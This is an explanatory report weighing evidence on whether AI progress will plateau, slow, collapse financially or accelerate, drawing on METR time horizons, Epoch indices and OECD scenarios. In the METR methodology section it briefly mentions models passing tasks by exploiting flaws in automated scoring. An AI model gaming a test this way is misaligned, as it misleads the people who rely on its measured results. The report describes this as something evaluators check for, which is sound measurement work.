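# Will AI Plateau, Improve Gradually, Fail or Take Off? What the Evidence Favours

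## What paths could AI take from here?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do work people normally do by thinking, such as translating, programming or proving theorems. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, most of the money and attention in the field has gone to general-purpose models, each of which can attempt almost any task a person can describe. These models have improved fast, but people who follow them disagree about what comes next: a halt, slower improvement, a financial collapse, or a runaway acceleration in which AI systems build their own successors.

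The disagreement is partly about evidence and partly about words. Two people who both say "AI will plateau" may be predicting different things, and only one of them may be right. Telling the predictions apart takes some knowledge of how companies make these models, because each path depends on whether some step of the process keeps working.

### How companies make a model

A model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, that together turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Developers set these numbers by training the model. In the first stage, pretraining, the model works through enormous amounts of text and other data, predicting each fragment from the ones before it. After each error, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make similar predictions slightly better. Researchers track progress with the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts data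 it has not seen, so a lower loss is better. Skills such as summarising and writing programs emerge at this stage as by-products of learning to predict, without being taught directly.

During the 2010s, researchers noticed that models improve predictably as developers add parameters, data and compute (the amount of calculation). The formulas that describe this pattern are called scaling laws, and developers have bet heavily on them. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) report in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* that the compute used to train frontier models, the most capable ones at any given date, has more than quadrupled each year since 2010. They also warn that scaling laws describe past data and don't guarantee the results of the next training run.

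The second stage is reinforcement learning. Developers give the model problems and reward the attempts that succeed. This works best on verifiable tasks, where a computer can check the result quickly, as with a sum that has a known answer or a program that comes with tests. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki treats this stage mainly as a way to draw out abilities the model already gained in pretraining.

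Developers can also use more compute while the model is answering, without changing its parameters. Since OpenAI released its o1 models in 2024, many systems have written out intermediate steps, checked them and tried again before giving a final answer.

The balance between these methods has shifted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, reports that since January 2025 gains have come increasingly from training after pretraining and from compute used when models run. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found that OpenAI's published losses changed little between GPT-4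 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and then began improving again with GPT-5.3. Someone who tracked only pretraining during that period could have concluded that AI had plateaued and been badly wrong about what the models could do.

Researchers use benchmarks to measure what AI models can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Benchmarks have known faults. Questions leak into training data, developers tune their models to popular tests, and most tests use short, tidy tasks with checkable answers, which leaves out much of what people do at work. One alternative to a percentage score is the time horizon used by the evaluation group METR. It is the length of task, measured by how long people take to do it, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%.

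### The four paths

A plateau is a lasting period in which the capability of the best models barely rises. A single disappointing year does not count. Capability here means what a system can do when tested. Hobbs and colleagues compare this path to passenger aircraft, which got much faster between 1930 and 1960 and then stayed at about 500 knots, because drag climbs steeply near the speed of sound.

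Gradual or asymptotic improvement means gains that continue but shrink over time. The parallel is antibiotics, which chemists discovered rapidly from the 1940s to the 1960s, then more and more slowly once they had made the easy discoveries.

Outright failure, or a bust, is a collapse in AI investment and in the value of AI companies. Unlike the other paths, it is about money, so AI capability could improve quickly, slowly or not at all while it happens.

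Takeoff is a rapid acceleration of capability, which people usually expect to come from AI systems doing AI research. In this loop, called recursive self-improvement, AI helps to build better AI, which then helps more. Many AI researchers and entrepreneurs believe that it will end in a "fast takeoff", according to the Noahpinion blog host's introduction to *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a sceptical essay by the futurist Ramez Naam (2026). Rapid progress alone is not a takeoff, because in a takeoff each doubling would come sooner than the last. Computer chips doubled in power roughly every two years for five decades, which transformed the world, but the doublings did not come closer together.

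The paths can also follow one another. AI could advance quickly until 2027 and then stop, a case Hobbs and colleagues mention. Or a bust could interrupt a takeoff that resumes years later.

### Capability, use and profit

"AI will plateau" might mean that the best models stop getting better, that people and firms stop adopting them, or that AI companies never earn back what they spend. Each has had some evidence behind it at some point, and one can happen without the others.

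AI can become more capable without users caring much. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, it correctly answered 99.6% of the questions on a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, against 42% for GPT-4o. It could finish 26-minute coding tasks with 80% reliability, compared with two-minute tasks for GPT-4o. Yet visitors to LMArena, a site where people compare the answers of two systems and vote, did not prefer it to the older model. Some of the experts Hobbs and colleagues consulted said this was because most people have no competition mathematics to solve. Tone also mattered, as many users found GPT-5 cold. An ordinary user could therefore sincerely report a plateau in a year when measured ability jumped, although votes on a website are only a rough proxy for use.

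Use of a technology can keep growing after its capability stops improving. Air passenger numbers, for example, kept climbing for decades after aircraft stopped getting faster. AI's capability has not yet stood still for long enough to provide a clear example. ChatGPT went from roughly 200 million weekly users in mid-2024 to around 800 million in late 2025, but its models improved over the same months. AI does show that a technology can be widely used before it is profitable. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, writes that the researchers behind Stanford's hundred-year study of AI see a technology that has gone mainstream and "is not yet paying its way".

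The best illustration of profit changing on its own is fictional. *The future of AI*, a set of scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, includes an ending called "a bright winter". In it, a huge training run disappoints in 2027, AI shares plunge and start-ups fold. Meanwhile, coding assistants, research tools and digital companions each attract tens of millions of users, and doctors keep adopting AI for diagnosis. The story draws on the dot-com crash, after which the internet continued to grow.

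*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK's Government Office for Science, scores capability and adoption on separate axes. Two of its five scenarios have the same slowdown in technical progress. In one, limited adoption brings little economic gain and less disruption than people expected. In the other, widespread use of freely available models displaces many workers despite the slowdown.

Even so, the three affect one another in the long run. Bigger training runs need investors, and investors eventually want returns, so if AI fails to make a profit, its capabilities can plateau too. That would take a while, since companies tend to finish the data centres they have already paid for. A plateau in capability could also scare off investors, so anyone who sees both at once will have to work out which came first.

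### Two meanings of "asymptotic"

The word "asymptotic" causes confusion because people use it in two senses. In the strict sense, a quantity approaches a fixed ceiling. Suppose a model gains 8 points on an open-ended scale in the first year, then 4, then 2, then 1, halving each year. The total gain approaches 16 but never reaches it. In the looser sense, gains shrink but the total has no ceiling. Suppose the yearly gains are instead 8, 4, 2.7 and 2, which is 8 divided by the number of the year. The first two years are the same, but this total passes 16 in the fourth year and eventually passes any number.

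A ceiling on AI progress would put some abilities permanently out of reach, whereas a slowdown without a ceiling would only delay them. A short record of progress is rarely enough to distinguish the two, and people who call progress "asymptotic" often do not say which they mean.

A plateau can also reflect the limits of a particular test. No model can score above 100%, so once scores level off at the top, the test can no longer measure improvement. Models reached the top of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems, some time after 2023, but on FrontierMath, a newer and much harder set of mathematics problems, their scores rose from 2% in 2024 to 20% in 2025.

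Pretraining loss has a floor above zero because text is partly unpredictable, and nobody knows where it lies. Pachocki expects the loss to improve more slowly as models approach that floor, while each small improvement brings a larger leap in ability. OpenAI's numbers so far are compatible with this. Its loss fell only a sixth, from about 0.91 for GPT-4 to about 0.76 for the model that began settling open problems in mathematics. Whether the pattern will hold near the floor is a guess, but either way, progress can slow on one measure while speeding up on another.

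### The OECD's scenarios for 2030

The paper by Hobbs and colleagues comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that advises governments. It offers the most concrete published version of these paths, in four scenarios for AI capability in 2030. One input is the length of software task that a model completes half the time, which starts at 137 minutes and follows a different growth rule in each scenario.

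| Scenario | Rule for task length | Length in mid-2030 | In hours of human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Doubles once, then stops | 4 hours | about 4 |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days | about 48 |
| Progress continues | Doubles every 7 months | 24 days | about 576 |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling comes 10% faster than the last | over 1 month | over 730 |

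The last column is included because a day in the paper means 24 hours. Its "24 days" is 72 ordinary working days, or more than three months of work, and its "2 days" is more than a working week. Even the slowing scenario multiplies task length about twentyfold. Task length doubles less often as that scenario goes on, but each year still adds more hours than the year before.

The scenarios match the four paths only loosely. "Stalls" is a plateau, "slows" is gradual improvement without a ceiling, and "accelerates" is takeoff. "Continues" falls between gradual improvement and takeoff. No row covers a bust because the scenarios describe only capability, though the possible causes of a stall include a sharp fall in investment.

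Hobbs and colleagues used information up to October 2025 and assigned no probabilities, so listing four scenarios does not imply that each has a 25% chance. The experts they consulted mostly described AI abilities in 2030 that fit "slows" or "continues", but considered a wide range of outcomes plausible. Hobbs and colleagues also acknowledge that the 10% in the last scenario is fairly arbitrary. If each doubling came 30% faster than the one before, the abilities in that scenario would arrive in 2027. At 3% they would arrive in 2034, and with no speed-up, in 2037.

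The Government Office for Science notes that METR's measurements had reached about 12 hours by February 2026, four months after the cut-off. That is already three times what the stalling scenario allows for 2030. AI could still plateau, but only at a higher level than that scenario describes.

The paper includes a variant of the stalling scenario called "AI as a narrow tool". In it, reinforcement learning keeps making models better at coding and mathematics, but the skill does not carry over to other work. Models still drift off course on long tasks and cannot chain small tasks together to reach a larger goal. The OECD rates AI on nine abilities from 1 to 5, with 5 roughly human level. In this variant, problem solving rises from 2 to 3 and the other eight scores do not change. This produces coding aids, theorem provers, design software for materials and decision support for doctors or lawyers.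 People who expect AI to become "useful but specialised" usually have something like this in mind. Their view depends on how far training on verifiable tasks improves performance on tasks that nobody can check automatically.

### What each path would look like by 2028

The OECD's rules still work if they start from a newer figure, such as 12 hours in February 2026. Over the 28 months to mid-2028, a plateau would allow one more doubling, to 24 hours. If progress slows, the doublings would take about 7, 9 and 12 months, so three would fit, giving 96 hours. Steady progress would allow four, giving 192 hours, and acceleration nearly five, giving about 350. Later measurements will change the starting point, but the projections for slowing, steady and accelerating progress will still be only about a factor of two apart, and measurement errors can be that large. The time between doublings will therefore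 be more informative than any single measurement, as will other kinds of evidence.

Under a plateau, the models of 2028 would do about as well as those of 2027, even on tests where higher scores were still possible. Companies would compete on price and convenience, and smaller models that run on phones and laptops would catch up with the best models. In CFG's plateau scenario, capability flattens by late 2026 and investment dries up. That date was too early, since OpenAI reported a steep improvement in its pretraining loss during 2026.

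If AI improves gradually, new models would be clearly better than the old ones but would come at longer intervals or at rising cost. If the narrow-tool variant is right, performance in mathematics and programming would keep improving faster than performance on messier work.

A bust would be the easiest path to spot, because share prices would fall, funding rounds would fail and companies would cancel data centres. The number of users might hardly change. Models could keep improving for a year or two on equipment companies had already bought, so good new models in 2028 would not mean the industry was healthy.

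The predictions for a takeoff are the boldest and, if wrong, should be the quickest to fail. Doublings would come closer together, and AI systems would find a large share of the new training methods themselves. Pachocki thinks an avalanche of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. Influential forecasts also have AI completing tasks that year that would take a person years, according to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026). Naam compared task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks with the companies' own records of AI at work, at 80% reliability, and found the extrapolations 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. By 2028 a real takeoff should be visible in those internal records too. If benchmark scores rise quickly while the internal figures rise slowly, gradual improvement would be the better description.

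## How fast are measured abilities improving?

Once models reach the top of a benchmark, researchers call it saturated and write a harder one. Scores on the new benchmark aren't comparable with scores on the old one, so single benchmarks are poor guides to long-run progress. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives the example of someone in 2013 with a chart of speech recognition scores. They could have guessed the scores for 2015, but could not have foreseen that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016.

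Two measures are designed to avoid this problem. METR's time horizon compares very different tasks by how long they take people, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) statistically combines many benchmarks. Both show faster progress since reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 arrived in 2024. The evidence is strong for programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and much weaker for other work.

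### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR, a non-profit, introduced its measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). By January 2026 its suite had 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take a person anywhere from about a second up to 30 hours. Each task has written instructions and a program that scores the result.

METR first works out how long each task takes a person. It pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to finish the tasks as quickly as they can, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow attempt raises less than it would raise an ordinary average. If two people take one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, compared with an ordinary average of two and a half.

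Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's data are too weak to support any conclusion about AI replacing workers. He says the sample of human testers is tiny and biased, and the tasks are contrived. A computer scores every answer, no task involves working with anyone else, and few penalise mistakes. METR concedes much of this. It likens its testers to new hires or freelancers who don't know the project, so a two-hour horizon does not mean a model can do what an experienced employee does in two hours. It has also found that models do worse on messier tasks.

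The complaint about testers casts more doubt on the length of the horizons than on their growth rate. If the testers took twice as long as they should have on every task, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be the same. Errors that grow with task length would distort the trend, and METR's data are weakest for the longest tasks. In January 2026, METR had human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest.

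METR then has the model attempt each task, typically six to eight times. Staff look for attempts that passed only by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve that links the chance of success to the logarithm of task length. The formula in a research note that METR published in March 2026 can be rearranged as:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{\beta}$$

The left side is the odds of success, or the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing. On the right, *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and β controls how quickly the odds fall as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the odds are 1 to 1, which is a 50% chance of success.

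Suppose a model passes 8 of 10 attempts at one-hour tasks, 5 of 10 at four-hour tasks and 2 of 10 at 16-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 4 to 1, 1 to 1 and 1 to 4. Each time the tasks get four times longer, the odds get four times worse, so β is 1. The 50% horizon is four hours, and the 80% horizon, where the odds are 4 to 1, is one hour. The curve also gives estimates for lengths that nobody tested, such as odds of 2 to 1, or 67%, at two hours. Real results never fit a curve this exactly, so METR chooses the values of *h* and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely.

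Another model could have the same 50% horizon and be much less dependable. If it passes half of the four-hour tasks but only two-thirds of the one-hour tasks, its β is 0.5 and its 80% horizon is 15 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, fit this pattern. METR first estimated its horizons at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

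### Is 50% too low a bar?

Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the field, argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the main weakness of these systems is reliability, which a chart of 50% success does not address. He is right about the current level of reliability. In May 2026 the best model on METR's chart, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, had a time horizon of around 16 hours at a 50% success rate, but about four hours at 80%.

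However, METR reports very similar growth trends at the 50% threshold and the stricter 80% threshold. The 80% horizon was a little over an hour for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and had more than tripled by the time METR added Mythos in May. Marcus's doubt remains unresolved at 99%, because METR would need many more very short tasks to measure a horizon at that level.

A model that fails half the time overall may still pass some tasks every time and fail others every time. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 passed about a third on every attempt, failed another third on every attempt, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of the unreliability therefore comes from differences between tasks, and less of it from chance. This is better for someone who gives a model the same kind of work every week than for someone who keeps giving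 it new kinds.

### Does twice as long mean twice as hard?

METR's curve assumes that a task's difficulty for a model rises in step with the logarithm of the time it takes a person. Two Berkeley statisticians, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They estimated the shape of the relationship from the data and found that tasks taking a person 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

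Their estimates predicted results on tasks not used in the fitting better than METR's method did. For some models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, the estimates fell outside METR's published ranges. Most of those models predate 2025. Recent leading models have horizons far longer than 30 minutes, a range where METR's assumption fits well.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. They also calculated an ability score for each model without converting it into human time, and after rescaling, these scores matched METR's published estimates almost exactly. METR's chart is therefore a reliable record of rising ability, but the minutes it gives for older models should not be taken literally. For tasks longer than the current ones, difficulty may not keep rising in step with time. It could level off again beyond 30 hours, and a model that reached that range would seem to leap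 ahead.

### The trend since 2019

METR first found in March 2025 that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 it enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models.

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6 times |
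| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The new-task figure for the whole period uses the old estimates for models from before 2023. The last column converts the doubling times into yearly growth.

With either set of tasks, the doubling time shortens as the starting date gets later, which is decent evidence that progress sped up. But the size of the speed-up depends on the tasks. Changing the tasks while keeping the same models cut the estimated post-2023 doubling time from about 5.4 months to 4.3. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR's range for the 4.3-month figure is 3.5 to 5.3 months.

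The estimates for single models are far less certain than the trend:

| Model | METR's estimate dates from | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | January 2026 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | January 2026 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 11 h 59 min | 5 h to 66 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | about 16 h | unreliable above 16 h |

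The January figures are probably a little high, because in March METR fixed a modelling mistake that had inflated the horizons of recent models by up to a quarter. The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), which puts GPT-5 at three hours after the fix. Going from three hours to 12 in the six months between the releases means doubling every three months. But if Opus 4.6's true horizon were five hours, the doubling time would be about eight months, and if it were 66 hours, about six weeks.

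In a March note, METR tested how much the Opus 4.6 figure depends on analytical choices that could reasonably have been different. Using other curve shapes lowers the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. Leaving out METR's public tasks lowers the Opus 4.6 figure by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few optimisation tasks on which the model did unusually well. (Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.) Correcting for errors in the human times might lower the figure by another 30% or so, but METR could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

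Because METR fits a logistic curve, a model's measured horizon can also fall when it does better on easy tasks. When METR re-ran the analysis as though Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Opus 4.6 had actually failed a few of those tasks, and without those failures the best-fitting curve was steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

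Most of these adjustments lower the 50% horizon, and many raise the 80% one. So the 12-hour estimate is more likely too high than too low, and the gap between the two thresholds is probably narrower than in METR's headline numbers. METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of error than any modelling choice, and its intervals already allow for that.

### When did AI pass the OECD's ceiling?

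METR's central estimate first passed the four-hour ceiling of the OECD's stall scenario on 19 December 2025, about two months after the OECD's cut-off for information, when METR added Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes. That result was not decisive, because the uncertainty interval started below two hours. For Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the whole interval was above four hours. Its estimate would still be 4.8 hours after the largest correction METR considered possible for errors in how long the tasks take humans.

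The comparison is fairer if the OECD's ceiling is updated to reflect the newer tasks. The original ceiling was twice 137 minutes, METR's first estimate for GPT-5. GPT-5 scores 214 minutes on the newer tasks, which would raise the ceiling to about seven hours. The central estimate for Opus 4.6 is above that too, though the bottom of its interval is not. Mythos, at around 16 hours, is at more than twice the updated ceiling. The best estimates had passed both ceilings more than four years early.

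### When a test runs out of hard tasks

METR needs some tasks a model can do and some it cannot to place the model on its scale. Lee explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems in the suite, so there was little to limit how high its estimate could go, and the interval stretches to 66 hours. By May METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and Mythos was the last model it added to that series.

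A test in this state can hide rapid improvement. On the curve from the first worked example, where β is 1, three imaginary models with true horizons of 30, 100 and 1,000 hours would pass eight-hour tasks 79%, 93% and 99% of the time. The third model's horizon is ten times the second's, but it would pass only about two more of 31 such tasks, so progress would seem to be levelling off.

The chart can also hide a plateau. Only a handful of tasks decide the result near the top of the suite, so a model that happens to be good at them looks like a breakthrough. A few optimisation tasks made the difference between a result of seven hours and one of 12 for Opus 4.6. Several results like that in a row could keep the chart rising after real progress had stopped. Lee wrote in April 2026 that nobody could yet tell whether the acceleration of the previous few months was real or a statistical artefact.

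The remedy is to write harder tasks, but they are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates the cost of adding 50 tasks of 32 hours each to METR's suite. Having two specialists complete each task would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not including task design.

METR released a new task suite on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the abilities most relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new suite includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially, though models remain weaker at tasks that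 call for judgement. Continued growth on longer tasks makes it less likely that the spring results hid a plateau. However, the lengths of the added tasks are estimates, so Witkin's complaint about too few human completion times applies even more strongly to them.

Naam reproduces a chart in which Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, estimates that the most powerful current models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. The estimate is an extrapolation from Anthropic's internal capability index. METR's old task suite could not have confirmed it, because the suite stopped at 30 hours.

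### Does the Epoch Capabilities Index agree?

The ECI comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. It relies on item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who took different exams. Each model gets an ability score and each benchmark a difficulty score, and the model's chance of success depends on the gap between the two. Since many models have results on more than one benchmark, easy old benchmarks and hard new ones can share a scale. It then matters less if models reach the top of one benchmark, provided that somebody keeps adding harder ones. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

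But a point on the index has no meaning outside it. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that benchmark scores can show that one model is better than another but not how much better, so they cannot settle whether AI progress is accelerating or stalling. This objection is serious because the same steady progress would look like acceleration if the top of the scale were stretched and like a plateau if it were compressed. Hours of human work are easier to interpret, though Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch shows that they are an imperfect measure too.

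The two measures tend to move together. Naam cites a rule of thumb that a gain of about five ECI points corresponds to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, the 20-point gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 corresponds to four doublings, or tasks 16 times as long.

In April 2026 Epoch checked for acceleration directly. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares four measures: the ECI, METR's horizons, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and checked which best predicted what came next. On the first three measures, progress since 2023 had clearly sped up. The best description was a pair of straight lines, one for older models and one for reasoning models. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to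 three times as fast. (For METR's horizons, a straight line means a constant doubling time.)

WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers have not trained their models for those conditions. Its results cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so a change of pace would be hard to detect.

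A switch to a faster but steady rate is not a takeoff, but Epoch could not rule out a takeoff because several curves with ever-faster growth predicted almost as well as the two lines. One company has since shown a sign of further acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's internal index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

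Epoch also cautions that the three accelerating measures lean heavily on programming and mathematics, so other abilities may not have sped up as much. Epoch's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's daily work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two with the highest ECI scores. Success on real work is rising, though from a lower base. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents finished on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

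## Can past progress show whether a plateau is near?

Past progress is weak evidence for or against a nearby plateau. Growth towards a ceiling looks almost the same as growth without one until it is about halfway to the ceiling, and measurements of AI are too noisy to show the difference much sooner. In February 2026, three researchers fitted a curve to METR's data which implied that growth was already more than halfway to a ceiling, but a new model passed that ceiling within weeks.

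### Why an S-curve looks exponential at first

An exponential grows by the same percentage in every period. An S-curve, also called a logistic curve or sigmoid, begins in the same way but slows as it nears a ceiling. If *h* is the length of task a model can complete and *t* is time, the formulas are:

$$h = a\,e^{kt} \ \text{(exponential)} \qquad h = \frac{L}{1 + e^{-k(t-m)}} \ \text{(logistic)}$$

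In these formulas, *a* is the length at time zero, *k* sets the growth rate, *L* is the ceiling, and *m* is the inflection point, the date when the logistic curve reaches half of *L*. Each year adds more hours than the last until *m*, and fewer afterwards. Long before *m*, the exponential term in the logistic formula is so large that the 1 beside it hardly matters, so the curve is nearly exponential, with growth rate *k*.

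A logistic curve that has reached 5% of its ceiling is 5% below the exponential it resembles, and one that has reached half its ceiling is 50% below. Suppose the best model's time horizon is about 10 hours and has been doubling every six months. These three curves, in hours, all describe that history:

| Years from now | No ceiling | Ceiling of 2,000 hours | Ceiling of 200 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
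| −3 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| −1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.5 |
| +1 | 40 | 39 | 33 |
| +3 | 640 | 485 | 152 |
| +5 | 10,240 | 1,673 | 196 |

Up to now the curves differ by at most 5%, but five years from now the highest is 52 times the lowest. METR's confidence intervals for recent models span a factor of four or more, so nobody could pick the right column from today's data. METR gives this as a reason for not fitting a logistic curve to its own chart, because when only the early part of the curve is available, small differences in the data produce very different ceilings.

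Lengthening doubling times give an earlier warning of a plateau. On a logistic curve, doublings take a third longer than at the start once the curve reaches a quarter of its ceiling, and twice as long at half. METR's doubling times have shortened since 2023, so if AI is on a single logistic curve, it was probably still far below the ceiling when METR's old series ended in May 2026.

Uncertainty about how long the tasks take people has little effect on this signal. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis allowing for that uncertainty. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, although the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. One possible bias remains untested. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger testers, their times would make those tasks look too short, which would lower recent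 models' scores and could put a false bend in the curve.

### The case that the bend has already come

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data support a plateau about as well as they support exponential growth. They fitted a single logistic curve to METR's original results for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and found an inflection point on 6 June 2025. METR had also tried a logistic curve, but found an inflection point far in the future.

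Part of the disagreement probably comes from how each side measures error. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in task length, while METR's exponential trend minimises errors in the logarithm of task length. Predicting double GPT-4's four minutes adds 16 to a sum of squared errors in minutes, while missing GPT-5's 137 minutes by just 10% adds nearly 190. Ge and colleagues' method therefore gives most of the weight to the last few models, which happened to lie close to a straight line.

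Their second model has a theory behind it. It splits ability into two parts that multiply each other:

$$h = c \cdot b(t) \cdot \bigl(1 + g \cdot r(t)\bigr)$$

Here *b* is base ability, which comes mainly from pretraining, *r* is reasoning ability, which is set to zero for models not trained to reason, and *c* and *g* are constants. Base ability and reasoning ability each follow their own logistic curve. On this account, bigger training runs drove exponential growth until they became too expensive, and reasoning then kept the total rising. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base ability, shortly after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until early July 2026, then flattens.

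Ge and colleagues also prove that a product of staggered logistic curves grows exponentially at first and flattens after the last inflection point. When quantities multiply, their percentage growth rates add, so the product's growth slows each time one of them levels off. The theorem explains how growth might end, but it doesn't explain why METR's trend sped up after 2023, because growth in a plain product of this kind can only slow down. The fitted model can speed up because of the 1 in its formula, which lets reasoning contribute almost nothing at first and a great deal later.

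They call continued exponential growth plausible and say they want to show how fragile the forecasts are, not offer their own.

### How those projections have held up

The single logistic curve has failed, because newer models have scored well above the ceiling it implied. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the supposed inflection, so if the curve passed near GPT-5's score of 137 minutes, the ceiling was at most about four and a half hours. On METR's newer tasks, where GPT-5 scores higher, the ceiling would be about seven hours. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February 2026, eleven days after the date on the preprint, and now puts it at 12 hours. Claude Mythos Preview followed in May at around 16 hours. The interval for Opus 4.6 starts at five hours, which is below the seven-hour ceiling, so noise could explain that result alone,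 but it is a poor explanation for two such results in a row.

This curve also fit the past data best, with a mean squared error of 27, against 204 for the two-part model and 340 for METR's exponential. As Ge and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison is unfair, because they chose the single curve to minimise that error. Despite fitting 15 data points closely, the curve was wrong about the next one.

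The two-part model is harder to test because METR's old series stopped in May, before the projections diverge. Both projections were already too low by then. Doubling GPT-5's score on the newer tasks every seven months gives less than nine hours by May, a little over half of what METR measured for Mythos.

Results from later in the year do not look like a plateau. Besides the gain on two-to-four-hour research tasks, OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. The odds of success roughly tripled in both groups. In March, tasks twice as long had half the odds of success, so tripling the odds is equivalent to handling tasks three times as long at the same success rate. That means task length doubled about every four months. Some of that gain may have come before July, though. Naam points out that the task length OpenAI's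 agents manage with 80% reliability grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict.

The speed-up in Anthropic's internal capability index points the same way. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's investigation of the company identified three unreleased models whose training ended between July and October. Naam attributes much of Anthropic's faster pace to catching up with its rivals, which would make that pace a poor guide to progress at the frontier. But METR's November tests of public models, by Kinniment and colleagues, also found rapid improvement. A plateau that began in July 2026 now looks unlikely, though a mild slowdown could be under way and not yet be detectable.

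### What if each new method starts another S-curve?

A common reply to plateau forecasts is that AI progress has always been a series of S-curves. When one method stops producing gains, another takes over, and overall capability keeps growing exponentially. The move from pretraining to reasoning is the obvious example. Ge and colleagues accept that METR's trend can be read this way, but such a reading is a bet on further breakthroughs. They think the bet is reasonable after a decade full of breakthroughs, but see no guarantee that more will follow.

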